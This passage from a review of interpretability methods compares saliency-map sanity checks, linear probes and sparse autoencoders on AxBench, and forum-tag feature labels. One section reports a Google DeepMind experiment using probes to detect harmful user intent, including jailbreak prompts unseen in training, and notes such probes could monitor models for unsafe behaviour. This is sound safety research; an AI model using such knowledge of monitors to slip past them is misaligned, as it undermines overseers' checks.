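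Later work questioned how much this test can establish. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the results come from the choice of pictures. If a cardinal is the only object on a blank background, even very different networks can respond only to the bird, so similar maps don't prove that a method ignores the network. In 2023, Binder and colleagues showed that strong activations in the lower layers tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly. They also found that uninformative maps can pass the test easily. The test can give reason to doubt a method, but it can't rank methods.

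A test with a random teacher would be particularly useful for re-label distillation, because its maps could have the shape of a bird even if the teacher were random. Hua and colleagues report no such test. Korznikov and colleagues use partly random sparse autoencoders for a similar purpose.

### Probes against sparse autoencoders

For language models, sparse autoencoders are usually compared with linear probes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AxBench*, using Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Google. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they trained a probe on 144 short texts, half of which contained it. The test texts included difficult cases, in which a related word appeared with a different meaning.

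The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, Wu and colleagues added the method's direction to the model's activations while the model answered an unrelated instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

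| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

(LoRA trains a small set of added weights. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.)

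The probe outperforms the sparse autoencoder at detection mostly because of the autoencoder's automatic feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used the 144 texts to pick the best feature, rather than relying on its label, the autoencoder closed about 90% of the gap. They acknowledge that the labels partly explain its poor results. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the probe, so the task evidently required little information that only a model's activations provide.

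The probe was worse than the sparse autoencoder at steering, despite being much better at detection. One likely reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the model represents it. Suppose a concept c adds 1 to the first of two activations, and both also contain the same noise n:

h = (c + n, n)

The ideal probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise and leaves c. But adding (1, −1) to the activations also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering. This could explain why the difference in means steers more than twice as well as the probe in the table, though the example doesn't prove it.

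### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set up a test that they thought would favour sparse autoencoders. The task was to recognise users with harmful intentions, including when a prompt contained a jailbreak (text designed to get round a model's safety training). The test prompts came from different datasets from the training prompts and used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in the training prompts that a probe limited to a few readable autoencoder features might avoid.

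The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe on a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the probe worked on prompts like those in training but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

They also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder must have lost information about harmful intent. The team decided to give lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders.

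Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, and that even an autoencoder that broke activations down perfectly might not help with that. Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, replied that he had also changed his mind because of other failed applications and known problems such as absorption. Marks's objection is reasonable for the probes on a few features, but it doesn't explain the results with reconstructions, since a perfect autoencoder would lose no information.

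The sparse autoencoders did help the team prepare the data, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which slightly disadvantages the autoencoders in the comparison because the ordinary probe might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines could identify such accidental patterns about as well. In that paper's tests, sparse autoencoders beat the baselines on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods brought no consistent improvement.

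### Better labels in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used forum tags to label sparse autoencoder features. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and measured how often each feature was active in each post. A feature active mostly in posts that users had tagged "baseball" got that label. They removed rare tags and features with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and layer.

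With these labels, steering came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums and far exceeded the sparse autoencoder results of Wu and colleagues, though prompting still did better. A check on 100 random features with their original labels largely reproduced those earlier results.

This is good evidence that poor labels had hidden what some features can do, but the two tests aren't equivalent. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether each method can produce it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features and keep the pairs that match best, so a concept without a good feature is never tested. Their labels are also simpler than AxBench's, and prompting improved with them too. But features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for the concept alone, and simpler labels don't fully explain that.

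They also tried leaving out the step that selects features by their effect on the output, and steering got only slightly worse. So features that respond to baseball also tend to make the model write about baseball. This helps in checking a feature's label, but it doesn't show that the model used the feature when it wrote a particular sentence. Showing that requires switching the feature off in that sentence, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the accountant.

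Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

### Matching the method to the question

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same teacher. Most of the direct comparisons on images used convolutional networks from before 2021, while the probe comparisons used Gemma 2, a family of models from 2024.

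RISE has the best-supported results for finding which part of a photograph mattered when only the teacher's outputs are available. It beat LIME on both scores in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests and again in the 2021 benchmark. RISE needs thousands of runs, so Grad-CAM is a sensible choice for large numbers of pictures if the teacher's layers are accessible. Re-label distillation might be better than either, but finding out would require running all three under the same conditions. SHAP makes most sense when the contributions have to add up to the prediction.

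Unlike these maps, ABELE's counterexemplars can show what would have to change for the teacher to classify the cardinal as a tanager. Counterexemplars are similar pictures that the teacher puts in a different class.

If the concept already has a name, a linear probe or a difference in means takes less compute than a sparse autoencoder and detects the concept at least as well. Smith and colleagues think such probes could already monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute. To learn whether the teacher *uses* the concept, one has to intervene on the teacher's activations. Judging by the steering results, the difference in means is a better starting point for that than the probe.

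The strongest case for learned features is that they can reveal concepts nobody has thought of, which probes can't do. Examples include XNN's lamps in kitchens and the brackets in Smith and colleagues' prompts. Nanda and Marks both see a use for sparse autoencoders in finding hypotheses, and the natural language autoencoders' results on the auditing benchmark also suggest that learned features can help with this. Simpler methods can sometimes find the same things, so it is worth trying a search of the training data or a probe first. Neither saliency maps nor single probes can replace transcoder graphs for tracing how one step in a language model leads to the next, and interventions can test each proposed link in a graph.
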